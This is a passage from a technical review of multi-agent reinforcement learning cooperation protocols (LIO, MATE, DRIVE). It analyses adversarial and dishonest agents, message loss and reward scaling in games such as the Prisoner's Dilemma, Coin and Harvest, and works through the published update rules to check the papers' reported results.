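Li and colleagues wanted an adversary that could change its approach during training. Their controller adjusts both the adversary's policy and its incentive function to reduce two losses. If G stands for an agent's discounted sum of shaped rewards, the losses are:

- L_incentive = −(G_adversary − average G of the others) + β × payments made
- L_policy = −s × (sum of everyone's G) + λ × D

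The incentive loss falls when the adversary gets further ahead of the others, with a charge for what it pays them. In the policy loss, the sign of s decides whether the adversary helps or harms the group: a positive s makes it raise the total and a negative s makes it lower the total. D is half the squared distance between its policy parameters and a reference policy, which keeps it from changing too abruptly. The controller minimises

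α₁ × L_incentive + α₂ × L_policy, where α₁ + α₂ = 1.

The adversary recalculates the two weights during training, looking for updates that reduce both losses at once. It must therefore know the other agents' rewards, including the payments they receive. The simpler attacks require less information, though LIO already assumes that agents know each other's environment rewards.

The group total in the policy loss includes payments, which LIO creates from nothing. An adversary with a positive s could therefore raise this total by paying more, without improving the group's task performance.

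When the adversary attacked LIO in Escape Room, its reward rose above those of the other agents, which fell or became more erratic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the controller had very little effect. Li and colleagues report that all agents' rewards stayed near zero in this game, but its payoffs to the two players never total more than −2, so they cannot both be near zero. The reward curves must therefore be rescaled or include payments, which makes this result hard to interpret.

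The researchers also tested Stag Hunt, in which each agent earns 5 if all of them hunt a stag together and 1 if it hunts a hare alone. Over 5,000 episodes and 10 runs, honest LIO groups of two, three and four agents gradually learned to hunt the stag. With the adversary, success fell towards zero for all three group sizes.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Reciprocators, a 2024 method that builds reciprocity into the agents' rewards:

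| Game | Success without attack | Success with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 4 agents, 3 pullers | over 80–90% | near zero |
| Escape Room, 4 agents, 2 pullers | over 80–90% | below 30% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 to 4 agents | about 90% | below 10% |
| Stag Hunt, 2 to 4 agents | 80–90% | near zero |

Most of these drops are weak evidence about the controller, because a single uncooperative agent is enough to cause them. One agent that always hunts hares makes the stag impossible to catch, and one that never moves makes escape impossible in the version of Escape Room that needs three pullers. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, one constant defector rules out mutual cooperation. Escape Room with two pullers is the exception, because three honest agents could have escaped by themselves and usually didn't. Either the controller actively disrupted them, or Reciprocators performs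 badly with any uncooperative member. Testing Reciprocators with an adversary that merely stays put would show which explanation is right.

### Simulated robots and a small computer

In both versions of their work, Nikkhoo and colleagues run Escape Room in Gazebo, an open-source simulator with realistic physics, using wheeled TurtleBot3 robots as the agents. In the 2026 version, the robots' starting positions and the map vary, and their sensors and movements are slightly noisy. The game, rewards and results are the same. An idle robot stops the two-robot group and the four-robot group with three pullers, but not the four-robot group with two. The simulation shows that the attacks still work with some physical noise, but it does not test them in a new kind of task.

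Li and colleagues also ran the agents' neural networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made for robots, and measured its processor load and temperature while the game ran on another machine. The controller caused more and higher bursts of processor activity and slightly higher temperatures but did not overload the device, so a robot could run the attack. The measurements do not show whether the attack succeeds on physical robots, although the paper's abstract presents them as evidence that it works beyond simulation.

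### Attacks that need special access

*PIMbot* covers only part of what an adversary could try. In a preliminary working paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) looked for weak points in three methods that help agents cooperate.

One of these methods gives agents shared beliefs about each other's private information. Fujimoto and Pedersen tested it in a trading game in which two agents exchange hints about the items they hold and then each request a trade. The attacker used the agents' internal parameters to work out which changes to their beliefs would do the most damage, and made those changes during training. After 1,000 episodes, the unattacked group found the optimal policy almost every time, while the attacked groups did so much less often. The test used 5 random seeds per group and favored the attacker, since even the smallest change to a belief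 was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They propose the other two attacks without testing them. In large groups, agents may learn from the average of what everyone observes, so an attacker could make many changes that are each too small to notice but add up in the average. In social dilemmas, an attacker could alter the victims' policy networks directly and earn a reward of 1 each time the victims fail to cooperate.

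An ordinary participant cannot do most of this, because it has no way to write to another agent's beliefs or policy. It also lacks the access needed for the attacks surveyed in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which an attacker changes a reward before the agent receives it or an action before the environment does. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review written alongside the thesis on exploitation, cites an experiment in the game StarCraft II in which manipulating a single agent's observations cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. But someone who can intercept signals like this has already broken into the system, and could also harm agents that don't use payments.

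### Attacks open to any participant

An ordinary participant could use all four of the original *PIMbot* strategies, although the constant payment of 50 works only if the protocol doesn't enforce a limit on payments. The strategies differ more in how much reward the adversary loses by using them. Staying put and reversing the reward both sacrifice the adversary's own gains, so they suit a saboteur and not a selfish agent. The adversary loses no reward by making the constant payment in LIO, but in a protocol with budget balance, sending 50 to each of three agents for 5 steps would deduct 750 from its reward in a game that yields at most 10.

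Ignoring payments is the most plausible attack, because the attacker gives up nothing, gains reward, and cannot be seen doing it by the others. The harm depends on the protocol. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses agents that cooperate by sharing what they have learned and moving towards agreement. If one adversary ignores the others' signals but keeps sending its own, the entire network ends up maximising the adversary's objective. In LIO, the same attack gives the adversary an advantage, but the others still learn from their own rewards.

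An adversary that ignores the payments it receives can still steer the others by paying them. In *PIMbot*, the adversary's incentive function learns to pay for behaviour that raises the adversary's environment reward. An adversary could also pay the others for behaviour that harms them. In Chelărescu's Harvest example, an agent with unlimited gifts rewards the others for exploring less and keeps most of the apples. LIO agents respond to the difference between payments, so paying selectively can change what they learn even where a constant would cancel out. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with several agents, suppose an honest agent pays the LIO maximum of 3 for cooperation and an adversary pays 3 for defection. Then x − y − 1 is −1, as if nobody had paid (calculated from the published rule). The 2026 controller could in principle learn to pay selectively, because it trains the incentive function,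 but Li and colleagues do not report what it learned to pay for.

Selective payment is also hard to recognise as an attack. Chelărescu defines deception as hiding one's intentions or convincing others that a poor strategy is in their interest. In the Harvest example, the intention is hidden but the payments are real, so a check for false messages would find nothing. The review suggests repeatedly testing an agent's policy to see if it exploits tempting situations, but calls this unethical because it means setting traps. Such a test could also miss an agent that changes later. For example, the reward-reversing adversary in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate perfectly for more than 40 updates before the payments turned it into a defector.

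## Token exchange with the power to object

In MATE, unlike in LIO, every agent that receives a token replies to it, and the reply can be a penalty. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022) introduced the protocol in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* and ran the first tests with agents that deviate from it. In 2024, Phan and colleagues added tests of different token sizes.

MATE agents send each other tokens of one fixed size, x, and a fixed rule determines when they send them. The agents therefore learn only how to act in the task, whereas LIO agents also learn what incentives to give.

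### Requests, responses and the shaped reward

After each step of the game, the agents exchange messages in two phases:

1. Each agent calculates its temporal-difference residual from its environment reward. If the residual is zero or higher, the agent sends a token worth x to every neighbour. This is the request.
2. Each neighbour that receives a request adds x to its own environment reward and recalculates its residual. If the result is zero or higher, it accepts and sends back +x. If the result is still negative, it objects and sends back −x.

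Each agent then learns from

shaped reward = r + max(requests received) + min(responses received),

where either term is 0 if no such messages arrive.

Suppose red, blue, green and yellow agents play Coin with x = 1, and all their value estimates are zero, so an agent is content when its reward is at least 0. If red takes a blue coin, it gets +1 from the game. Green and yellow are content and send requests, which add 1. Blue has lost 2, and red's token offsets only half of that, so blue objects, which subtracts 1 and leaves red with a shaped reward of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If red leaves the coin alone and neither green nor yellow takes it, all four agents are content and red gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so red does better by leaving the coin.

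Blue has this power because red takes the minimum of the responses it receives. If red added them up instead, the acceptances from green and yellow would outweigh blue's objection. Phan and colleagues chose the maximum and minimum so that a majority could not "vote out" a single dissatisfied agent. The two rules also keep the shaped reward between r − x and r + 2x, however many neighbours an agent has, but only if every token has size x.

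The 2022 paper is inconsistent about the upper limit of the response term. Its printed algorithm starts the term at 0 and can only lower it, so an accepted request would add nothing to the sender's reward. Under the formula, an accepted request can add x, and later analyses use the formula.

### How tokens change the Prisoner's Dilemma

Altmann and colleagues worked out the payoffs that MATE produces in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To see where they come from, suppose both agents in the running example have been choosing at random, so each expects an average reward of −1.5 per round. If this expectation doesn't change between rounds, the residual is the reward plus 1.5.

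- If both cooperate, each has a residual of +0.5. Both send requests and both accept, so each gets R + 2x.
- If one defects, the defector has a residual of +1.5 and sends a request. The cooperator has a residual of −1.5 and sends none. It objects if x is below 1.5. The defector gets T − x, and the cooperator gets S + x.
- If both defect, each has a residual of −0.5. Nobody sends anything, so each gets P.

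With x = 1, the row player receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + 2x = 1 | S + x = −2 |
| Defect | T − x = −1 | P = −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, or x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, it is at least as good if S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. Altmann and colleagues combine the two into

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

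In the running example, the two thresholds are 1 and 1/3, so x must be at least 1. Phan and colleagues' default value of 1 only just meets this condition, because cooperating and defecting against a defector then both yield −2.

Smaller tokens can still support cooperation that has already begun. If p is again the probability that the other agent cooperates, an agent's own probability of cooperating now moves in the direction of

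p(3x − 1) + (1 − p)(x − 1).

With x = 1, this is 2p, so cooperation grows as long as the other agent sometimes cooperates. With x = 0.5, it is p − 0.5, so cooperation grows only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time. With x = 0.25, it is always negative, so cooperation declines. These values follow from the payoff table and are not experimental results.

With x = 1, the table holds only if both agents expect more than −2 and no more than −1 per round. Agents that start by choosing at random have expectations within this range, but these may move outside it as their behaviour settles.

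### Results when everyone complies

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with LIO, Gifting and naive learners, using 20 runs per method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE and LIO were among the most efficient methods. In Coin, MATE was the most efficient with both two and four agents, and LIO came second. MATE also had the highest own-coin rate, the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour.

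In Harvest with 6 agents, all of these methods were about equally efficient. With 12 agents, MATE was the most efficient and stayed stable, while the other methods improved at first and then slowly declined as agents froze each other more often. The LIO agents could give rewards of at most 0.25 per step in Harvest, where an apple is worth 1, so they could do little to persuade other agents to leave an apple. However, the researchers had chosen the general training settings to suit LIO and naive learning, and used them unchanged for MATE.

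These results are for the version of MATE that uses the temporal-difference residual. A second version compares each reward with the agent's average shaped reward so far in the episode. Agents using it ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though its requests and responses work the same way. Cooperation therefore depends on the test for whether an agent is content, as well as on the right to object.

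### One agent leaves the protocol

The deviation tests put one protocol deviator in a group that otherwise follows MATE. Phan and colleagues tried three variants, all of which let the deviator escape objections:

| Variant | Sends requests | Answers requests | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | No | r |
| Request | No | Yes | r + max(requests) |
| Response | Yes | Yes | r + max(requests) |

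The Request deviator gets no responses because it never asks for any. The Response deviator gets them and ignores them.

In four-agent Coin, all three variants made the group less efficient than full MATE, but it was still more efficient, with a higher own-coin rate, than a group of naive learners. Complete did the most damage. With Response, the group was still slightly more efficient than a fully compliant LIO group. With Request, it was less efficient than the LIO group but had a higher own-coin rate. Phan and colleagues take the difference between Request and Response as a sign that starting exchanges matters, since the Response deviator still rewards others when it is doing well.

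The deviator could directly cause much of the loss in Coin. Suppose three agents take only their own coins, and the fourth takes any coin it can reach. If the fourth agent gets to half of the others' coins first, the group earns an average of 0.25 per coin, compared with 1 under full cooperation and −0.5 if all four ignore colour (calculated from the rules of Coin). Efficiency could therefore fall by three quarters without any change in the honest agents' behaviour, and it would still be above the level of naive learners even if the protocol had no effect on the deviator.

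Complete may also weaken the honest agents' restraint. In the Coin example with x = 1, an agent gets 1 for taking another's coin and 2 for leaving it. But a Complete deviator never objects, so taking its coin yields 3. Honest agents cannot tell whose coin it is, so they get about 1.67 on average for taking someone else's, and the advantage of leaving it shrinks from 1 to 0.33. The other two kinds of deviator still object when they lose a coin, which preserves the full advantage. This calculation fits the finding that Complete was the worst, but the published group averages do not separate the deviator's behaviour from everyone else's or show whether the deviator earned more than it would have by complying.

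None of the variants caused any loss in 12-agent Harvest. Phan and colleagues attribute this to communication range, which is local in Harvest and global in Coin.

This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in group size. One deviator belongs to half of the possible pairs in a group of 4 agents (3 of 6), but only a sixth in a group of 12 (11 of 66). Harvest might therefore have shown little loss even if all agents could communicate with each other. The harm also differs, since taking a coin immediately lowers a particular agent's reward by 2, whereas overharvesting reduces later growth for everyone nearby.

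Harvest may also leave little room for cooperation to fall. In the version used in *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), naive learners reached an efficiency of 1,220 and MATE only 1,177. If naive learners do as well as MATE agents, replacing one MATE agent with a naive learner should make no difference. But Phan's team did find an advantage for MATE in its own 12-agent version, and the group performed worse when enough messages failed, so Harvest could have shown some loss in their tests. Running 12-agent Harvest with global messages, or Coin with a limited range, would show how much of the difference is due to communication.

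None of these deviators sends false objections. The minimum rule protects a lone victim by letting a single objection set the response term. An agent that always replies −x would exploit this, because its reply would set that term for every neighbour that sends it a request. If such an agent also sends a request every round in the running example, its honest partner gets +1 from the request and −1 from the response whether it cooperates or defects. These cancel out, so the partner again earns 1 more by defecting (calculated from the published rule).

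### Lost messages

In their tests of lost messages, Phan and colleagues set δ, the probability that an attempt to send or receive fails, to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8.

In four-agent Coin, MATE began to lose cooperation at a failure rate of 0.1. It still did better than naive learning at every failure rate, with an efficiency of at least zero and an own-coin rate of at least 0.5. LIO also did better than naive learning throughout, but its own-coin rate was only 0.3 to 0.4, and at a failure rate of 0.8 it was less efficient than random play.

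In 12-agent Harvest, MATE continued to perform well up to δ = 0.4, but its performance dropped sharply at 0.8. Even at 0.8, it did best on every measure except equality (how evenly the agents share the rewards), which fell below the level of random play. LIO declined slightly as failures increased, starting at lower failure rates than MATE did. Phan and colleagues attribute this to LIO's need for global communication.

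The failure rates understate how much communication the agents lose. A request must be sent and received, and so must the response, so a full exchange has four chances to fail:

| δ | Requests that arrive | Exchanges that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.16% |

These percentages are calculated from the description of the test. They make the result for Harvest more impressive, because they mean that MATE tolerated losing nearly two thirds of its requests. They also support the idea that group size protected Harvest from the deviators, since a single deviator disrupts only a sixth of the pairs.

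The result for Coin at δ = 0.8 is hard to explain. With so few messages, taking another agent's coin would lower the collector's expected token income by only about 0.04, while the coin is worth 1. The agents should therefore have behaved almost like naive learners, which take coins of any colour and so have an own-coin rate of about 0.25 with four agents, but their rate was at least twice that. Either very rare tokens have a much stronger effect than the formula predicts, or the simulation dropped fewer messages than the description implies. Counting the delivered messages would show which explanation is right.

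### Tokens of the wrong size

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with token sizes of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In four-agent Coin, a token size of 1 was clearly the best. With any other size, MATE was less efficient than both LIO and random play, although it always beat naive learning. Tokens of 0.5 and 2 still gave a higher own-coin rate than LIO.

Small tokens made agents behave more like naive learners. With tokens above 1, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move elsewhere and collected the coins alone.

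The Coin example shows how this can happen. With value estimates of zero, an agent's shaped reward in the four-agent game would be:

| Token size | Takes own coin | Takes another's coin | Leaves another's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Of the tested token sizes, only x = 1 makes leaving the coin strictly better than taking it. At 0.25, the objection is too weak. At 2 or more, the token covers the victim's whole loss, so the victim accepts and theft is as profitable as collecting a coin honestly. Sending the bribe also doesn't reduce the sender's reward, because MATE does not deduct tokens, and the victim's acceptance returns the same amount to the sender.

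By this calculation, any size above 0.5 and below 2 should work in the four-agent game. Altmann and Winter's team tested more sizes, up to 8, with 5 random seeds each. As the number of agents increased, the range of good sizes narrowed, and 1.5 seemed best. With two agents, tokens of 2 worked as well as tokens of 1. The maximum rule may explain this difference. In a two-agent game, a victim that is worse off sends no request, so the collector loses that token. In a larger group, bystanders still send requests, and the collector gets the same token from them.

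Cooperation also fell when Altmann and colleagues let the agents in the two-agent game use different token sizes, and it fell further as the difference grew. Even the combination of 1 and 2 did worse than two equal tokens of either size. They call the result a manipulative form of cooperation, in which the agent with the larger token has more influence. If nobody enforced a common size, an adversary could therefore attack simply by sending larger tokens. Under MATE's published rule, an agent that sent tokens of 4 in two-agent Coin would earn 5 for taking its partner's coin, with 1 coming from the coin and 4 from the partner's acceptance.

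Harvest was less sensitive to the token value. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 all gave more cooperation than the other methods, while 0.25 gave the worst efficiency, equality and sustainability (how late in the episode agents are still collecting apples). With a value of 4, most agents stopped harvesting because they gained more by staying near each other and exchanging tokens. Agents with no neighbours in view had no tokens to gain, so they harvested greedily, and equality fell below the level of naive learning.

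The right token size also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all payoffs in the running example doubled, the smallest sufficient token would double to 2. When Altmann and Winter's team shrank the rewards in two-agent Coin to a tenth of their usual size, a token of 1 was five times the victim's loss. MATE's own-coin rate was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for naive learning and 0.97 for a variant that adjusted its token size during training. In 2026, Altmann and colleagues changed the scale or level of rewards in four ways during training, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin and Harvest. MATE withstood only one of these changes, a steady increase, and only in Harvest. In some other cases it did worse than naive learning.

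Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust the tokens. In *MEDIATE*, agents agree on a common token size. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) instead have agents share signals of how much their situation has improved and penalise themselves when outcomes are unequal. Mizuno et al. report faster learning than with MATE in a four-agent environment.

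### Objections to routine exploitation

A MATE agent objects when it does worse than it expected, so a victim that has learned to expect exploitation may stop objecting. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's value estimate is trained. The published algorithm trains it on the shaped reward, which includes tokens.

Suppose an agent in the running example is used to mutual cooperation and has a value estimate of −20. Its partner then starts to defect every round, while the agent keeps cooperating. With x = 1, the victim gets −3 from the game and +1 from the defector's request. With γ = 0.95, its value estimate therefore moves towards −2/(1 − 0.95) = −40. If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the victim's responses change as follows:

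| Updates | Value estimate | Residual including the token | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −1 | Objects |
| 10 | −33.0 | −0.35 | Objects |
| 20 | −37.6 | −0.12 | Objects |
| 50 | −39.9 | −0.005 | Objects |
| Fully adjusted | −40 | 0 | Accepts |

These figures are calculated from the published rule with an assumed learning speed. The defector still loses a full token with each objection, but the margin by which the victim objects disappears. By update 20, an estimate that was too low by 2.4 would turn the objection into an acceptance. The same happens with any token size, because the victim comes to expect S + x per round, exactly the amount it compares with its expectation.

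Once the victim accepts, the defector gains a token instead of losing one. The defector's expectations then rise until a reward of 0 is no longer an improvement, and it stops sending requests. The victim then gets −3 per round and no token, as it would without the protocol. If the victim is still learning, it will probably start to defect too, since defecting would give it −2. Mutual defection is therefore more likely than lasting exploitation.

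Irregular exploitation draws more objections than constant exploitation. If the partner cooperates in one round out of ten, the victim expects about −1.8 per round instead of −2, so it objects to every defection, by a margin of 0.2. MATE should also respond well to a first defection between agents that are used to cooperating, because the victim still expects much more than it gets. The protocol may therefore be better at preventing exploitation than at ending it.

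Cooperating agents can stop thanking each other in the same way. If two of them came to expect the payoff table's R + 2x = 1 every round, their reward of −1 from the game would fall below their expectations, and they would stop sending requests until those expectations dropped again. The payoff of R + 2x is therefore temporary. Cooperation can survive this because an agent that defects against a surprised partner gets T − x = −1, no more than it gets by cooperating without tokens.

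The version of MATE that compares rewards with the episode average ended in mutual defection, which is some indirect evidence that objections fade. Its expectations adjust within an episode instead of over many updates. A victim that gets −3 + 1 = −2 in the first round then has an average of −2, so it accepts from the second round onwards. Fading objections explain the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma better than late or rare rewards, to which Phan and colleagues attribute this version's weakness, because the game gives an informative reward every round.

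Some training methods would prevent the fading. In their 2026 experiments, Altmann and colleagues rescaled each agent's returns to an average of zero before training its policy and value estimate. A constantly exploited agent would then keep a value estimate near zero, and −3 + 1 would always count as bad. But two cooperating agents, who get −1 each, would never send a request, because −1 is also below that estimate. Phan and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't rescale returns this way. A direct test for fading would pair a MATE agent with a partner that always defects and count how often the agent objects as training goes on.

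## Exchanging reported rewards, and what a false report does

MATE's tokens have a fixed size, so they become too weak when the rewards in a task grow and too strong when those rewards shrink. DRIVE, which Altmann and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. The penalty then scales with the task's rewards, and nobody has to choose its size. However, agents must report their rewards to each other, and the protocol does not check these reports.

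### Requests that carry a reward

The agents exchange requests and responses in two phases, as in MATE, but the messages have different contents:

1. An agent whose temporal-difference residual is zero or higher sends its environment reward to every neighbour. This is the request.
2. Each neighbour compares the reported reward with its own average reward since the current training epoch began, and sends back the difference:

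reply = neighbour's average − reported reward.

A negative reply means that the sender has just earned more than the neighbour usually does. Both sides then adjust what they learn from:

shaped reward = r + min(replies received) − min(replies sent).

Either term is 0 if there are no such messages. The printed algorithm omits this default for an agent that sends a request and gets no reply, which would give the agent an infinite reward, but the paper's appendix gives the intended value of 0. As in MATE, taking the minimum means the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty.

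### Why T and S change places

Suppose that in the running example one agent always defects and its partner always cooperates. The defector earns 0 and reports it. The cooperator is doing badly, so it sends no request, but it answers the defector's. Its average is −3, so its reply is −3 − 0 = −3. The defector learns from 0 + (−3) = −3, and the cooperator learns from −3 − (−3) = 0. In general terms:

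- defector: T + (S − T) = S
- cooperator: S − (S − T) = T

If both agents make the same choice every round, each one's average equals the other's report. All replies are then 0, and R and P stay as they were. The row player therefore learns from:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = −1 | T = 0 |
| Defect | S = −3 | P = −2 |

By cooperating rather than defecting, an agent gains R − S against a cooperator and T − P against a defector. Both differences are positive in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation is the dominant strategy without any tuning. In the running example, both differences are 2, whereas a naive learner gains 1 by defecting.

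The defector's own reward cancels out of this result. An agent that sends an honest request and receives no request learns from r + (neighbour's average − r), which equals the average of its worst-off neighbour. The cooperator learns from the number that the defector reported. When reports are honest, this exchange makes the protocol work, because the defector learns from its victim's losses and the victim learns from the defector's gains.

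The exchange changes only the learning signal, though. The cooperator still earns −3 from the game, and the pair's efficiency is still −3. The exchange helps the cooperator only if the defector learns from the penalty and stops defecting.

With two agents, DRIVE is budget-balanced, because one agent subtracts from its reward whatever the other adds. This does not hold for larger groups. If a defector reports 0 to two cooperators that each average −3, the defector loses 3 and each cooperator gains 3, so the exchange adds 3 to the group's total reward.

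Anyone implementing DRIVE should use the formula in the full paper, because the conference abstract by Altmann and colleagues has the signs reversed. The reversed formula would give the defector 3 and the cooperator −6.

### How the penalty builds up

The swap assumes that the victim's average has already fallen to S, but the penalty is smaller earlier in an epoch. Suppose two agents cooperate for 10 rounds and one then defects in every round while the other keeps cooperating. The victim's average falls from −1 to about −1.2 after one defection, −2 after 10 and −2.8 after 90. Under the published rule, the defector learns from these same values, so the first defection leaves it only about 0.2 worse off than the −1 of mutual cooperation.

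Altmann and colleagues intended this delay. If agents compared single rewards, one lucky or unlucky step could cause a large transfer. With an average, the protocol responds to systematic exploitation and is mostly unaffected by noise.

This reverses the weakness of MATE, whose victims may stop objecting once they learn to expect exploitation. A DRIVE victim's reply does not depend on its expectations, so constant exploitation brings the largest penalty if the defector keeps sending requests, which is less certain. In the experiments, the agents train their value estimates on returns rescaled to an average of zero, so the defector's estimate should stay near zero. Its reward of 0 from the game then gives a residual close to zero, so a small error in the estimate can determine whether it sends a request (calculated from the published rule).

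For larger groups, the paper proves that cooperation remains dominant when agents play a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and run a separate DRIVE exchange for each game. The proof does not cover the protocol used in the experiments, where each agent has a single reward and takes the minimum of all its neighbours' replies.

### Tests with changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with naive learning, LIO, MATE and inequity aversion, a 2018 method in which an agent lowers its own reward when others earn more or less than it does. They tested the methods on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and 12-agent Harvest. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of 10 episodes each. For the two-agent games, they also included published results for LOLA and a successor, POLA-DiCE.

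With unchanged rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. The two had the highest own-coin rates in two-agent Coin, ahead of POLA-DiCE. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative than MATE in four-agent Coin and slightly less cooperative in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE's cooperation was stable and competitive with that of the other methods.

The main experiments then multiplied every agent's reward by a factor that depended on the epoch m:

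| Change | Factor | Course over 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 0.001m + 1 | From 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | e^(−0.001m) | From 1 to 0.018 |
| Steps | 10, plus 1 for every 1,000 epochs | Starts at 10 |
| Damped wave | (1 − m/4000) × cos²(0.002m) | Near 0 around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, and 0 at the end |

The damped wave also added 0.001 to each reward. The researchers suggest such changes could come from rising demand, worn sensors, a move from simulation to the real world, or inconsistent human feedback.

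The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the damped wave, cooperation occasionally dipped but soon recovered. It dipped because every action earns almost the same reward when the wave is near zero. LIO withstood all four changes in four-agent Coin but deteriorated in the other games, especially under the damped wave. MATE failed almost everywhere, and inequity aversion never did better than naive learning in either version of Coin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-agent Coin, DRIVE was the only incentive-sharing protocol that outperformed naive learning, LOLA and POLA-DiCE.

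The settings of the other methods explain much of this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO could give an incentive of at most 3 per step. An incentive must exceed the gain from defecting, which is 1 multiplied by the factor in the table, so LIO's incentives were too small after epoch 2,000 of the steady increase and throughout the stepped version. MATE kept its token of 1, although a tenfold increase in the payoffs calls for a token of 10. Under exponential decay, MATE's token was always large enough to meet the published condition, but cooperation fell, probably because a token worth far more than the victim's loss works as a bribe, as it did in Coin.

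Inequity aversion started from an even worse position. With the paper's coefficients (5 for earning less than others and 0.05 for earning more), a cooperator exploited by a defector learns from a reward of −3 − 5 × 3 = −18, and the defector learns from 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15. Defecting against a cooperator is still better than cooperating, and cooperating with a defector is far worse than under the original payoffs. To remove greed in this game, the coefficient for earning more would have to exceed 1/3 (calculated from the published payoff table).

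The experiments show that DRIVE needs no retuning when rewards change, and that fixed settings fail. They did not compare DRIVE with *MEDIATE*, which adjusts its tokens during training, so they do not establish that DRIVE is better than other adaptive protocols.

### Changes that could still cause trouble

The paper also gives a proof that DRIVE is unaffected when everyone's rewards change by r′ = cr + b, where c is positive and both c and b are constant within an epoch. When agents subtract one reward from another, b cancels and c multiplies every difference equally. The agents also rescale their returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the learning step stays the same.

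But the proof leaves out the test that decides who sends a request. The test combines the raw reward with a value estimate that should stay near zero, because the agents train it on the rescaled returns. Suppose every payoff in the running example falls by 5, to T = −5, R = −6, P = −7 and S = −8. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a defector's reward of −5 is now far below its value estimate. The defector therefore sends no request, gets no penalty, and again earns 1 more than by cooperating.

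This is a prediction from the published description. The experiments could not have revealed the problem, because three of the four changes only rescale the rewards, which leaves T at 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the fourth raises them slightly. Repeating the test with a constant subtracted from all payoffs would show whether the prediction is correct.

The changes also affected all agents equally, while a worn sensor would normally affect only one. Suppose two agents cooperate, but one has a faulty sensor that doubles its losses, so its average is −2 instead of −1. Its healthy partner reports −1 and receives a reply of −1. If the faulty agent sends no request because it seems to be doing badly, the partner learns from −2 and the faulty agent from −1. Both agents have followed the rules, but the partner can't tell the sensor error from a lie.

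### A defector that understates its reward

None of the DRIVE experiments includes a dishonest agent. Phan and colleagues had tested MATE with agents that skipped steps and with lost messages, but for DRIVE they discuss such cases only in theory. Altmann, Zorn and colleagues published a journal version, *Dynamic Reward Incentives for Emergent Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, in August 2026. Its abstract again describes tests with changing rewards and mentions none with dishonest agents.

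Earlier work on agents that share the search for the best action also implicitly assumes that participants are truthful, as Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*.

The theoretical discussion covers two kinds of misreporting: sending a request without doing well enough to justify it, and sending a false reply. It does not cover reporting a false reward in a request, which is the most obvious lie for a defector.

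Take the earlier pair again, in which one agent always defects and the other always cooperates and has an average of −3. The defector's true reward is 0. By the published rule, its report has the following effects (these are calculations, not experimental results):

| Defector reports | Cooperator replies | Defector learns from | Cooperator learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
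| −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| −5 | 2 | 2 | −5 |

If the defector reports −3, it escapes the penalty, and both agents learn from their original payoffs. If it reports −5, it gains 2 on top of its payoff from the game, and the victim loses 2. Each further unit of understatement moves one more unit from the victim to the defector, and the protocol sets no limit. A report of −100 would leave the defector with 97 and the victim with −100.

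The defector needs no special access to choose its lie. If it first reports 0 honestly, it can work out the victim's average from the reply of −3. A defector can also avoid the penalty by sending no request, but a false report lets it collect a reward as well.

The lie may not let the defector exploit its partner for long. If the defector reports −5 whatever its partner does, the report lowers the partner's reward by about the same amount for either action. Leaving aside any requests the partner sends, the partner then has the game's usual reason to defect, because −2 is still better than −3. Both agents would probably end up defecting.

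An adversary could keep its partner cooperating by varying its reports. Suppose it always defects, but reports 0 when its partner cooperates and −5 when its partner defects. The partner's average hardly changes in a single round, so cooperating is now better for the partner by 5 − 1 = 4. The adversary would have to ignore the penalties that its reports of 0 bring. Reports then work like LIO's payments, except that they can also punish and have no maximum size.

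In larger groups, a false report can benefit the liar without harming the victim. An agent that receives several requests subtracts only the lowest of its replies, which is its reply to the highest report. If an honest neighbour reports −1, a defector's false report of −5 has no effect on the victim's reward. The defector still gains, because its own reward depends on the replies to its report.

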